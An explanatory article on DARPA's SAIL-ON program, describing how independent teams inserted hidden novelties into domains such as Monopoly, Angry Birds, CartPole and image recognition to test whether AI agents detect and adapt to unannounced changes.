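# How DARPA's SAIL-ON program tested AI agents on changes they were not told about

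## What was SAIL-ON, and what did it count as novelty?

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. It ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA paid some research groups to build AI agents, programs that play a game, steer a simulated machine or label images. It paid other groups to change the agents' task environments without warning and measure whether an agent noticed the change and how well it performed afterward.

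Most AI research takes place in a closed world, where the rules and the kinds of things an agent can meet stay fixed. In chess, the standard example, an opponent may play an unexpected move, but it will always be a kind of move the program was built to handle. In an open world, the rules themselves may change. Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON, asked readers of DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) to imagine that, halfway through a game, rooks could move like bishops. A program built only for the old rules would still treat its king as safe from a rook on the same diagonal, and could lose without detecting that the rules had changed.

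People usually deal with this by collecting new data and retraining the system. Senator pointed out that the makers of self-driving cars could do this because they had data from tens of millions of miles of driving, but that nobody could gather comparable data for military vehicles travelling off-road in hostile country. SAIL-ON therefore asked for agents that could, without human help, recognize that the world had changed, work out how, adjust their behavior, and then update their model of the world.

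Pat Langley, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives a less military example of the same problem in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022). A drone is exploring the Amazon rainforest, and its skills work well until a spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks from above, or fog blinds its camera. The drone must then work out, from a small amount of experience after the change, when its expertise stopped being accurate and how to revise it to finish the mission.

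### Novelty as a violated assumption

DARPA's March 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". An explicit assumption is one that a programmer wrote down, such as a line of code that fixes the chessboard at eight columns. An implicit one may never have occurred to anyone. For example, a Monopoly agent might have learned a strategy that works only because every game in its training used two dice.

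The assumptions concern a particular task world, which the program called a domain. Under this definition, adding a third die is a novelty, but a run of bad rolls is not, however rare, because an agent that knows the dice are random already allows for it.

The definition doesn't specify how much a change must matter. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who built the Monopoly domain, give two examples in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. A Monopoly player may put houses on a property only after acquiring every property of that color. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are the only two of their color. If Boardwalk turns lime-green, each becomes the only property of its color and its owner can build on it at once, so a good player should change plans. If both turn lime-green together, the game plays exactly as before, and an agent that can't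 adapt will do fine as long as its code can handle an unfamiliar color.

In a military example, an agent whose model holds that missiles fly at most 50 km encounters one that flies 51 km. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) accepts this as technically a novelty but sets such cases aside as a nuisance with little effect on the agent. The definition determines which changes may go into a test, but someone still has to choose the ones worth testing.

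### Goals, phases and domains

DARPA wanted the program to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, create AI systems that act effectively in open worlds, and demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains, including a military one. It planned 42 months of work, starting with an 18-month phase for building infrastructure and initial capabilities. Two 12-month phases would follow, for harder challenges and for checking military relevance.

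*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which Senator co-authored, looks back on the finished program. It reports that DARPA selected ten teams to build the agents and six evaluation teams to build the domains, write the hidden novelties and score the results. Program documents call the agent teams TA2 and the evaluation teams TA1, where TA stands for "technical area". The program held three major evaluations, and each added more types of novelty and more domains for agents to handle.

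DARPA asked for domains in which a competent AI program already existed, so that there was an ordinary level of performance to compare against. Five of the resulting domains were interactive:

- Angry Birds, a video game in which the player launches birds at pigs sheltering among blocks of wood, ice and stone
- CartPole, a classic control problem in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it
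- Minecraft, the game of gathering materials and crafting things from them
- Monopoly
- VizDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter *Doom*

The other two domains, image recognition and activity recognition, were perceptual. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj et al., 2022) describes activity recognition as classifying what people are doing in video.

An agent in an interactive domain has a goal and acts on its surroundings, so it can investigate. If a stone block in Angry Birds behaves oddly, the agent can fire another bird at it and watch what happens. An image classifier can do nothing to a photograph. It depends on the domain for feedback, for instance by requesting the correct labels for some of the new images. Holder and colleagues call the two settings fundamentally different for detecting and adapting to novelty, and this is a reason to be wary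 of any single score averaged over both. (One trap for readers of the literature: Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a talk on lessons from the program, calls the interactive domains "activity domains". Activity recognition is not one of them.)

The military domain was a separate simulation. In the scenario Chadwick and colleagues describe, an agent controls a fighter jet and must destroy an ammunition store while evading two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds when the missiles have their usual range, but when that range increases, they shoot the jet down. An agent that doesn't recognize the change keeps sending aircraft and losing them.

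By the end of the program, each agent had to handle every type of novelty in three domains and in the military one.

### The eight types of novelty

The program sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes, so that the tests would cover different kinds of surprise. The table gives the final version of the list of categories, with chess examples from Holder and colleagues.

| Type | What changes | Example from chess |
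|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals of their own | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | Other actors that do have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | What happens when entities act on each other | Capturing an opposing piece also costs the agent a piece |
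| Environment | Conditions that belong to no particular entity | Every three turns, all pieces shift forward one square |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes of state that no agent's choice brings about | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

Within any of the eight, an evaluation team could introduce a new class of thing, change an attribute, or change how the world is represented. In Monopoly, a new kind of building besides houses and hotels would be a new class, and a different color for Boardwalk would be a changed attribute. Turning the Angry Birds screen upside down changes the representation.

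The "goals" type covers changes in the aims of others, although the chess example could suggest that the tested agent gets a new objective too. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a missile site that stops defending the ammunition store and sets out to destroy the jet. They hold that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

The list went through several revisions. DARPA published the first version in 2019 as a prototype, warned that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order, and invited applicants to correct it. Around 2020, Kejriwal and Thomas treated class, attribute and representation as the categories. A later list had the eight types above, but with "rules", meaning constraints on every entity at once, in place of "environment". Chadwick and colleagues print that version and assign objects to the first phase, agents through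 interactions to the second, and rules, goals and events to the third. Doctor, Task and colleagues also give it in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), and add that the teams later graded novelties as easy, medium or hard. The Angry Birds testbed in *NovPhy* (2023) uses the list with environments. "Level 6" may therefore refer to different kinds of novelty in different SAIL-ON papers.

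Program documents call the list a "novelty hierarchy", but the types aren't ranked, so an event novelty isn't automatically harder than an object novelty. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) explains that the word "hierarchy" was kept for historical reasons. It also reports that the plain-language definitions were loose enough for different groups to apply different standards.

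Chadwick and colleagues concede that some novelties belong to more than one type, and say that they chose the best fit. In the military scenario, they file a broken sensor that sends no data under "relations" and one that sends false data under "interactions". They file the sudden arrival of an enemy fighter under "events", though a fighter with a mission would seem to fit "agents" at least as well. The types are useful for checking that a test covers a wide range of changes, but they are a weaker basis for comparing, say, "relation" scores in Monopoly with those in CartPole.

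### The complaint about self-made tests

In its 2019 call, DARPA criticized earlier evaluations in which the novelty was "created by the researchers developing the solutions". Holder and colleagues also object that the same person often designed and evaluated the agent, so the novelties were never truly unanticipated. They say such experiments misrepresent what agents can do in open worlds and lead to systems that fail in real use.

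Suppose a researcher is building a Monopoly agent and wants it to handle surprises. She imagines that properties might change color, so she has the agent recount the color groups before every decision. Then she writes ten test games in which properties change color, and the agent adapts in all ten.

Suppose someone else then gives the agent a game with extra dice, a change that Kejriwal and Thomas offered in a public demonstration of their simulator. Owning a whole color group is valuable partly because an opponent may land on one of its properties and then on another with the next roll. Connecticut Avenue, for example, is three squares past Oriental Avenue in the same group. The probability of rolling a total of three is 1/18 with two dice, 1/216 with three, and zero with four. Color groups therefore earn less with extra dice, while owning all four railroads still brings in significant income,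 so a good player would reconsider what to buy. The agent counts the colors again, finds no change, and plays as before.

The ten successes show that her code handled the one change she had in mind when she wrote it. They provide almost no evidence about how it would handle changes she never thought of. She doesn't have to cheat for this to happen. She designed both the agent and the test, so whatever she overlooked is missing from both.

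Scheirer argues that novelty detection is especially sensitive to leaks from the people who generate the novelties, because a leak artificially narrows the huge space of possible changes. An agent team that learned only that "something about color" would change could ignore nearly every other kind of change.

DARPA recognized that agent teams would need to invent their own novelties for research, and encouraged them to share these. But it didn't want those novelties used for the final score, so SAIL-ON kept agent teams and evaluation teams separate and required every agent to be tested in several domains.

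### What a test consisted of

An instance is one unit of a task, such as one game of Monopoly, one level of Angry Birds or one image to label. A trial is a series of ordinary instances followed by novel ones. After each trial, the evaluators reset the agent so that nothing it learned carries over to the next. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, defines these terms and a third, the baseline agent, which is a state-of-the-art program for the ordinary version of the domain with no special means of handling novelty.

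The evaluators needed the baseline agent because a raw score after a change is hard to interpret, since some novelties make a task easier. If an agent clears more Angry Birds levels after a change, it may have adapted, or the pigs may have become easier to hit, in which case an ordinary program would improve too.

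## Who wrote the hidden novelties, and what were the agent builders told?

The evaluation teams wrote the hidden novelties. The agent builders knew the ordinary domain well and had a rough idea of the kinds of change to expect. They didn't know what the specific changes were or when in a trial one would occur.

### DARPA's plan

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals divided the work into three technical areas. Each evaluation team (TA1) would supply a single domain and a novelty generator, software that inserts changes into that domain. Each agent team (TA2) would enter its agent in several but not all of the domains. DARPA planned to fund only one TA1 team per domain and to have at least two TA2 teams use each domain.

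DARPA closed the third area, TA3, to bidders and reserved it for a team from government laboratories and federally funded research centers. The team would independently verify the agents' results in every phase and run a final test, the capstone, in a military domain with its own novelty generator.

DARPA told would-be evaluation teams that their most important challenge was to keep agents and their researchers from easily predicting the novelties. It preferred generators that produce unpredictable changes over ones that pick from a long list of prepared situations.

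An organization could bid in both areas with separate proposals, and DARPA could fund either or both. An organization that won both kinds of contract would be writing the test for its own agent, so each proposal had to explain why that agent would gain no advantage over other agents when it faced the organization's own generator. DARPA suggested two ways to ensure this. The organization could stop information from flowing from its agent researchers to its generator researchers, or commit to using other teams' domains. DARPA said it had no preference between these and would consider other methods.

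The first suggestion concerns a less obvious leak than test writers tipping off their colleagues. DARPA also wanted to avoid a generator "biased in any unknown or subtle way towards any TA2 approach". Suppose the agent researchers have built a Monopoly player that recalculates every rent before each move. The person writing the generator hears about it over lunch and starts to think of rent changes as a natural thing to write. The test now suits that agent, even though nobody has told the agent team anything.

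Using only other teams' domains removes this problem, because the organization never scores its own agent. A promise not to talk is a weaker safeguard. For the conflict specific to SAIL-ON, DARPA asked for an explanation. It could have been stricter, as it was with a related conflict. Its general policy prohibits a contractor from giving the agency advisory or technical support while also doing research for it.

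### The teams

The ten agent teams outnumbered the six evaluation teams, as DARPA had planned. Holder and colleagues report that the program put a firewall between the evaluators and the agent designers, so that novelties would be "truly unknown and unknowable to the agent and its designer". DARPA had also planned one domain per evaluation team, but Washington State University (WSU) built generators for both CartPole and VizDoom.

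Published work identifies some of the other teams that wrote novelties. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and Purdue University received an initial $1.2 million as a joint team, according to Baker's *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, a news article from the institute. The institute worked on Monopoly and Purdue on ride-sharing, which isn't among the seven domains that Holder and colleagues list. Xue, Pinto and colleagues built the Angry Birds domain at the Australian National University and describe how in *Science Birds Novelty*.

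A group from Arizona State University and Tufts University entered an agent that plays Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. The Palo Alto Research Center and the University of Pennsylvania built an agent called HYDRA, Smart Information Flow Technologies built OpenMIND, and Charles River Analytics built Coltrane.

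Chadwick and colleagues, who worked on the military domain, came from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, the Naval Research Laboratory and CUBRC. CUBRC, in Buffalo, New York, supplied the software for running simulated battles.

### What the builders received

The details varied by domain and over time, but agent teams generally had:

- the ordinary domain to practice in
- an interface, meaning the agreed format in which the domain sends the agent its observations and the agent sends back its moves
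- a sample generator with example novelties
- the broad categories of novelty
- the scoring measures and practical limits, such as time per game
- in Monopoly, small sets of used novelties after an evaluation

The evaluators withheld the novelties they used for scoring, the software that produced them, and the change point.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who built an agent to play Monopoly, knew that a trial was 100 games against three opponents that the evaluators had programmed. They also knew that one novelty would enter at some point and stay, and that a full game could take at most three hours. The evaluators didn't tell the team which novelties were possible. When the team published its scores, it still didn't know which specific changes its agent had faced.

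The team responded by having the agent judge positions using quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, which it updated whenever the game departed from its expectations. Nobody had to tell the team that rents might change, because anyone who has worked with a Monopoly simulator can list the quantities it stores, and an evaluator could alter any of them. The ordinary game was therefore a substantial hint, and builders might still guess a hidden novelty. That seems fair, since a builder who prepares for a change in any stored quantity has prepared for a great many changes.

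WSU's public package for builders, the Portable Generator, includes mock novelties at three levels of difficulty and a sample agent program with gaps for a team's own code. Builders can set when the change occurs in a trial (by default, 30% of the way through) and whether the software notifies the agent that novelty has arrived. If it does, they can also vary the level of hints. In 2019, DARPA had asked bidders whether their agents would need this kind of help. Notifying an agent of a change lets its builders study how it adapts separately from how it detects the change.

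The evaluation teams also kept their code secret in different ways. In Monopoly, the evaluators collected each finished agent and ran it against a private generator. WSU let agents connect over the internet to a university server, which sent observations and received the agents' responses, so the evaluators didn't have to install and run other people's software. The server hid the code that made a novelty but not the novelty's effects, because agents needed to observe those to act. A team could save the observations and study them later.

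### Monopoly in detail

Kejriwal and Thomas named their Monopoly platform GNOME, for Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments. They published the simulator, several programmed opponents, and a generator with example novelties such as extra dice. They kept the generator they used for scoring private, which was practical because they had written the novelty generator as a module separate from the game.

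Around the start of 2021, the private library held about 45 to 50 novelties. This made it closer to a list of prepared situations than to the unpredictable generator DARPA preferred. A novelty could still involve chance, though. For example, GNOME might pick a random number of dice, from three to five, at the start of each game, so the agent would have to cope with a varying number.

Before each formal evaluation, the Monopoly evaluators ran the agent in what they called a bake-in period to check that it didn't crash. For example, if an agent's code listed the eight property colors and the board now had a ninth, the program might stop with an error before making any decisions. The evaluators would then learn nothing about whether it could have adapted.

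It isn't obvious that such a crash should be excused, because a fixed list of eight colors is an explicit assumption, and violating such an assumption is what SAIL-ON meant by novelty. Kejriwal and Thomas treated these crashes as a software problem and tried to design the simulator so that novelties would rarely cause them. I think that was a reasonable choice for research on game strategy.

 Someone who had to deploy the agent would care about the crash as well.

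The evaluators also had to worry that the software itself might reveal a novelty. Suppose the generator adds a field, never present in an ordinary game, to the data that the simulator sends each turn. An agent could report novelty as soon as it saw the field, without understanding Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas expected agents not to use such cues deliberately, and to rely instead on their prior model of the game and on what any player could observe, including the other players' actions. They acknowledged that "an element of good faith is always necessary in such evaluations".

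It is easier to place this kind of trust in a handful of funded teams than in the public, and DARPA's plan required the agent teams to give their code to the government team, which could in principle look for tricks. The word "deliberately" leaves a gap, because a program that learns to spot any difference in its incoming data may come to depend on the stray field without its builders noticing. The detection score would then mean very little, even though nobody had acted in bad faith. Evaluators could check for this by adding meaningless fields to ordinary games and counting how often the agent raises an alarm.

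### Was it double-blind?

Kejriwal and Thomas call this kind of experiment "double-blind", by which they mean that the teams developing the agents are independent of the team that injects the novelties and runs the experiment. The term usually means something different. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, because an assessor who knew might see the improvement she hoped for.

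AI researchers sometimes blind their assessors. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), for example, evaluators rated records of complete games on a five-point scale without knowing which system had played or how its developers had trained it.

In SAIL-ON, the agent builders were clearly not told what the novelties were or when they would appear. The evaluators inserted the novelties, so they always knew when each one began. It is less clear how much they knew about the agents. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), which describes a Monopoly agent that faced more than 60 hidden novelties, reports that the evaluators received no information about the agent's architecture or methods. But Kejriwal and Thomas, writing as evaluators, mention that two of the three teams they had tested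 by then used techniques such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so at that stage the evaluators knew at least the general approach.

This matters less than it would in medicine, because a program counts the games an agent wins and nobody has to judge whether it seems better. Bias is more likely to enter earlier, when someone decides which novelties to write, and keeping the agent's design from the evaluators protects that step. "Hidden tests by an independent team" would describe the method more accurately than "double-blind".

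The protection also makes novelties harder to design. A novelty is supposed to violate an assumption in the agent's model, but evaluators who know nothing about the agent can't know what those assumptions are. They have to target the assumptions of a typical program and accept that some changes won't violate any assumption in a particular agent's model. For instance, a change in rents wouldn't be a novelty in this sense for an agent that looks up the rent before every move.

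### Cooperation across the firewall

The planned contract terms suggest that the firewall between the evaluation teams and the agent teams was rather loose. DARPA planned to include a clause in every contract requiring the teams to maintain "a free and open information network" with one another. Evaluation teams had to supply generator software, documentation and technical support, and agent teams had to return their results and comments on the generator. Both sides would revise the list of novelty types together, and the principal investigators would meet about every six months. There was also informal help. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023), which describes a Minecraft-based test platform, thanks colleagues in SAIL-ON for comments and help with early testing.

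Some of this cooperation was unavoidable. An agent can't play in a simulator whose messages it can't read, so the teams have to agree on a format and fix it when it breaks. They can do that while keeping individual novelties secret, such as Boardwalk turning lime-green. The same clause also set rules for protecting confidential information that one contractor received from another.

They are harder to reconcile on the general direction of the tests. Holder and colleagues report that in the final phase agents also had to characterize each novelty, in a language that the agent teams and domain teams had agreed on. A shared vocabulary for describing changes reveals something about which changes to expect. If it had words for rent, price and color but none for alliances between players, a builder with limited time would know to focus on the first three.

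The separation between novelty writers and agent builders looks weakest in the military domain. Under DARPA's plan, the government team would both write the novelties and make any adjustments the agents needed to run in its simulation. In 2023, the program's last year, Chadwick and colleagues published a list of possible novelties, including missile launchers that move and launchers that turn out to be decoys. Holder and colleagues cite a later paper about agents in a military simulation, which three of the government researchers wrote with one of HYDRA's builders. None of this shows that anyone tuned an agent to the capstone test, but a good score on it is weaker evidence that an agent can handle unforeseen changes than a good score in a domain where the two groups worked separately.

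### Learning the evaluators' habits

Kejriwal and Thomas occasionally released small sets of novelties they had already used, so that the agent teams could improve before facing the unreleased ones. Because the same people had written both, a builder who studied the released set would learn something about those writers as well as about the game.

Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer argue in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) that novelties guided by a human expert are limited by what that expert knows and carry the expert's biases. For example, an expert might fixate on new kinds of objects and neglect changes to actions and events.

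Angry Birds offers a way to see how strong such habits can be. Xue and colleagues published 12 sample novelties with their domain, and wrote six hidden ones for a 2021 competition. The competition was open to outsiders and was separate from SAIL-ON's own evaluations, but the novelties came from the same university team. Five of the six hidden novelties have a close relative among the samples:

| Published sample | Hidden novelty in the competition |
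|---|---|
| A new type of bird that looks like a dark pig | A new type of bird that slides along the ground |
| A pig with a new appearance | Pigs turn red |
| The red bird becomes bouncier | The red bird launches with more force |
| The screen image rotates by 180 degrees | The game flips upside down |
| The colors turn to shades of gray | Red and blue trade places in the image |

The sixth was an egg-shaped object that reduced the player's score by 10,000 points when hit. Even this one resembled a sample, a block with an unusual score. A team that had prepared for the samples would have been partly prepared for most of the hidden test.

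Knowing an author's habits helps a builder much less than knowing the test. A builder who expects some change to the red bird still has to write an agent that can work out which change it is. SAIL-ON also required each agent to work in several domains, whose authors presumably had different habits. Still, if a team's scores rose from one evaluation to the next, part of the rise could have come from the team learning what the evaluators tended to change. The best way to check would be to bring in new authors for the last round and see whether the scores dropped.

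Software can help invent novelties. Bercasio and colleagues start with a formal description of a domain's objects, actions and events. A program alters that description to produce about a hundred or more candidate novelties. A developer then picks one, builds it into the game and tests whether it changes a baseline agent's results. Once the formal description existed, each novelty took two to four hours. In one of their VizDoom novelties, the player drifts 15 degrees to the left after every turn. An agent that had won 991 of 1,000 ordinary games won none with this change.

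A person still chooses from the candidates, so Bercasio and colleagues go too far when they write that their process removes human bias. But the candidates include ideas that person might never have had.

### Checking the results from outside

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported how often their agent won against hard "class" novelties, but neither they nor their readers could find out what any of those novelties were. If the agent did badly, neither group could tell whether it had met a truly difficult change or a bug in the generator.

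Bugs are a realistic worry. WSU's change log for its public package lists fixes for an oddly applied push force in CartPole, VizDoom enemies that sometimes failed to act, and a random-number fault that made CartPole results harder to reproduce. Anyone who uses the public package can find faults like these, but only the evaluators, and perhaps the government team, could find them in a hidden generator.

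Holder and colleagues admitted in 2025 that separating domains from agents in this way "makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results". They accept this drawback because they consider the separation "essential to build open-world agents". If builders could read the test in advance, they could anticipate its novelties, and the program would return to the self-made tests it set out to replace.

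That is a good argument for secrecy until the final evaluation but not afterward, because a retired novelty gives nobody an advantage once the program has ended. DARPA seems to have recognized this from the start. Its 2019 call required teams to deliver the data needed to reproduce their results to a DARPA repository, and said the agency might share some or all of it with other researchers. In the meantime, verification by the government team partly substituted for peer review.

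A good deal of SAIL-ON code is public. Holder and colleagues point readers to a collection on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Also available are GNOME with its example generator, the CartPole and VizDoom package, the Angry Birds domain, and the software that Bercasio and colleagues used to propose novelties. With these, a researcher can repeat the procedure, write new novelties and test a new agent on them. Reproducing the program's own scores requires the exact novelties behind them, but the WSU package supplies mock novelties and the public GNOME generator supplies examples.

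## How did a single trial run?

Pinto and colleagues set out the procedure for training and testing an agent in a form that fits any domain:

1. During training, the agent sees only ordinary instances.
2. The trial opens with more ordinary instances, and the agent doesn't know how many.
3. At the change point, the evaluators switch to novel instances without announcing it.
4. Every instance from then on is novel, until the trial ends.
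5. The agent attempts each instance once, in the order given. For each one, the evaluators record its score and the probability it reports that the world has changed.
6. After the trial, the agent goes back to the state it was in when training ended.

### Why the rules exist

The first rule keeps the change a surprise. If a Monopoly agent had already practiced with three dice, a game with three dice would test what it remembered from training. Evaluators can't fully enforce this rule, because agent teams wrote their own practice novelties, and one of these might match a hidden one.

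A trial opens with ordinary instances so that false alarms are possible. If novelty began with the first instance, an agent that announced a change immediately would always be right. The length of the opening must also be unknown to the agent, which could otherwise count instances and announce the change at the right point without detecting it.

The novelty persists because the program focused on lasting changes. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a household robot, which faces a sudden and long-term change every time its owner buys a new item. Persistence also gives the agent time to use what it learns. If rooks moved like bishops for only one game, an agent that worked this out by the end of the game would have no chance to use it in later games.

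Each trial contains only one change, which makes alarms easier to judge. Suppose rents doubled in game 10, a third die appeared in game 20, and the agent raised an alarm in game 22. The evaluators couldn't tell whether it had reacted slowly to the rents or quickly to the die. This rule also means the protocol doesn't test gradual changes, changes that later reverse, or several changes in a row, all of which happen outside the laboratory.

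The agent gets one attempt at each instance, in a fixed order that puts the ordinary instances first. In Angry Birds, an agent that could choose its levels might look ahead for strange ones, and an agent that could replay a level could experiment without penalty. The agent may learn during a trial, but Kejriwal and Thomas note that it may not go offline to retrain. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent designed for this kind of restriction. When it detects a new rule, it updates its model of the rules and practices on imaginary games between turns.

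The agent reports a probability because some changes take time to confirm. Peng and colleagues' agent keeps a record of fixed facts, such as the price of each property, so it can detect a new price as soon as it sees one. A loaded die takes longer to detect. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% probability that a die now lands on six half the time. Each six triples the odds that the die is loaded, and any other result multiplies them by 0.6. After six sixes in ten rolls, the probability is about 49%, and one more six raises it to about 74%.

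The agent also states a detection threshold, and the evaluators count any probability above it as a report of change. With a threshold of 50%, the agent in this example would report a change on the eleventh roll. With a lower threshold, it would detect the loaded die sooner but raise more false alarms when a fair die happened to land on six several times. On GNOME, the Monopoly platform, the agent only had to give a yes-or-no signal once it was confident.

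The reset ensures that every trial tests the same agent. Without it, an agent that had met three dice in one trial could recognize them in the next, and the second trial would no longer measure its response to something new.

Domains reset the agent in different ways. WSU's *Installing and Running Novelty Generator* describes a procedure in which the agent's own software saves a copy of itself after training and restores it before each trial, so the evaluators depend on the builders' code to do this properly. In the Minecraft-based domain, the test software shuts down the agent's program at the end of each trial, according to *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*.

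Because no trial depended on an earlier one, WSU could also let several copies of an agent run different trials at once. If a trial made no progress for an hour, perhaps because the agent had crashed, the server deleted the unfinished work and offered the trial to the next available copy. This was a small exception to the one-attempt rule, although the new copy started with no memory of the failed attempt.

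### A Monopoly tournament

Kejriwal and Thomas call a trial in GNOME a "tournament". Their example tournament has 40 games, with novelty from game 10 onward. The agent plays games 1 to 9 under the ordinary rules, and the evaluators record the fraction it wins.

Suppose the novelty is the varying number of dice. GNOME picks three, four or five dice with equal probability before each game from game 10 through game 40. The rule for choosing the number stays the same, so this still counts as one lasting change.

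The agent can see the extra dice on the first roll of game 10, but working out what has changed takes longer. If game 10 has four dice, the agent might conclude that Monopoly is now played with four. However, game 11 has a two-in-three chance of using a different number, and the chance that the first three novel games will show all three possible numbers is only two in nine.

The change also raises the average roll from 7 to 14, so players go around the 40-square board about twice as fast and collect the $200 for passing Go about twice as often.

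The agent has 31 novel games in which to adjust. The evaluators record how often it wins across all 31 and how often it wins toward the end, when it has had time to learn. They run several tournaments for each novelty, because a few lucky rolls can decide a game of Monopoly.

The change point varied within a narrow range from one tournament to the next, which made it harder for a team to write the number into its code. Kejriwal and Thomas count it slightly inconsistently. They describe the first *k* games as ordinary, but in their example *k* is 10 and only nine games are ordinary. Anyone rebuilding the test would need to settle this first, because an alarm in game 10 is a false alarm if ten games are ordinary but a perfect detection if only nine are.

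The format also changed over time. In the 100-game trials that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report from 2021, the novelty could start in any game, so a trial might contain very few ordinary games or very few novel ones.

Some novelties can prevent a game from ending. In one GNOME demonstration, every colored property turned green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Two players often ended up owning one each, and neither would sell. Since everyone kept collecting $200 per lap, most of these games tended to go on forever.

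An evaluator needs a rule for stopping an instance. Polycraft ends a game when the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of time (300 seconds by default). It also adds a penalty for every action and ends the game when the total passes 1,000,000.

### Trial-sets and experiments

Pinto and colleagues define a trial-set as a group of trials with the same change, and an experiment as a group of trial-sets. For example, 20 tournaments with the dice novelty would form one trial-set, another 20 in which rents double would form a second, and the two together would form an experiment.

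Luck varies within a trial-set while the change stays the same, so the average over a trial-set shows how the agent handles that change. An average over the whole experiment can hide large differences between changes. For example, an agent that detects the extra dice in every tournament and the doubled rents in none would have an overall detection rate of 50%.

GNOME's private library could supply about 45 to 50 trial-sets. The public Polycraft collection is larger, with 547 scenarios, each in three versions of 100 games (164,100 games in total). Three trials per scenario is rather few for judging how reliably an agent detects a particular change, because an agent that succeeds in two of the three could have almost any true success rate.

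### Telling the agent that the world has changed

Evaluators ran trials under two conditions. In system detection, the agent had to notice the change for itself. In given detection, the evaluators told it when the change occurred.

In Polycraft, the test can be the same under system detection and given detection except for one field, named "Distribution", in every reply the game sends to the agent. Under system detection, the field always reads "Uninformed". Under given detection, it reads "PreNovelty" during the ordinary games and "Novelty" afterward.

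An agent might do badly after a change because it never noticed the change, or because it noticed but didn't know what to do. Comparing its results under system detection and given detection helps to separate these explanations. For example, an agent might win 75% of ordinary Monopoly games but, after a change, win 40% under system detection and 65% under given detection. The 25-point gap between the two conditions is the performance the agent lost by having to detect the change without help. It includes losses from missed changes, late alarms and any false alarms that led the agent to alter its play for no reason.

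The remaining 10-point drop, from 75% to 65%, is harder to explain. The agent may have adapted poorly, or the new game may be harder to win.

A small gap is also ambiguous. The agent may detect changes well, or it may be unable to benefit from being told about a change. It may also not need to be told, like the Monopoly player that looks up the rent before every move.

In given-detection trials, the agent is told when the change happens, but not what has changed. The hints in WSU's public package have five settings. With ten trials for each combination of eight novelties and three difficulty levels, an experiment needs 240 trials for system detection and another 1,200 for given detection with all five hint settings.

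### Images and video

In the perceptual domains, a trial also moved from ordinary to novel instances, but the agent labeled images or videos instead of playing a game. A software library, Sail-On Client, connected the agent to an evaluation server. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!* describes the library as supporting tests of "vision centric" agents.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes a session that begins when the agent's side requests a list of tests. For each test, the agent receives the identifiers of a small batch of images, works out its answers and posts them to the server. It repeats this with each new batch until the test is complete.

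The agent gives two kinds of answer. For each image, it scores every class it knows, plus one for "unknown". A classifier trained on 20 species of bird would therefore give 21 scores, and all unfamiliar species would share the last one. The agent also reports the probability that the world has changed. This probability can stay low when a single strange photograph fits no known class, since one photograph may not show that anything has changed for good. It can also rise when there are no new species, for example because a new camera blurs every picture.

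In these domains, the program called notice of the change the "red light". Under given detection, the agent received the identifier of the first novel image. In the listed steps, this comes before the first batch of images, so an image agent may have known in advance where the change would come. A Polycraft agent learned of the change only when the novel games began.

One of the values given to agents may also have revealed the change point. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API*, a reference guide to the library's code, lists "pre_novelty_batches" among the values an agent receives at the start of a test, but doesn't explain it. If this was the full number of ordinary batches, the agent could work out when the change would come. It could instead be a smaller number of opening batches that the agent may safely treat as ordinary, which would help it learn what normal data looks like.

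The evaluators let an image agent ask for correct labels, within limits that DARPA SAIL-ON's *Feedback* sets out:

- The agent must first declare that novelty has arrived.
- It must already have submitted its own answer for the image.
- It can ask only about images in the most recent batch.
- It has a budget for each round, which in evaluations was 10%.

If a round is one batch of 50 images, the agent can get five labels. It must answer before it sees them, so it can't copy them into its answers. It must also declare novelty first, so it can't use labels to find out whether anything has changed. This makes adaptation depend heavily on detection, because an agent that misses the change never gets any labels to learn from. A false alarm gets the agent labels early, but the detection counts as failed.

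The labels also don't identify species the agent wasn't trained on. A kingfisher, for example, is labeled "unknown" if the agent was never trained on kingfishers. The agent learns that the bird is new to it, but not what species it is or whether the next unknown bird belongs to the same one.

The library also supports document transcription, which isn't among the seven domains in the program's retrospective account. In that task, an agent could learn the correct class and how many single-character corrections its transcription needed.

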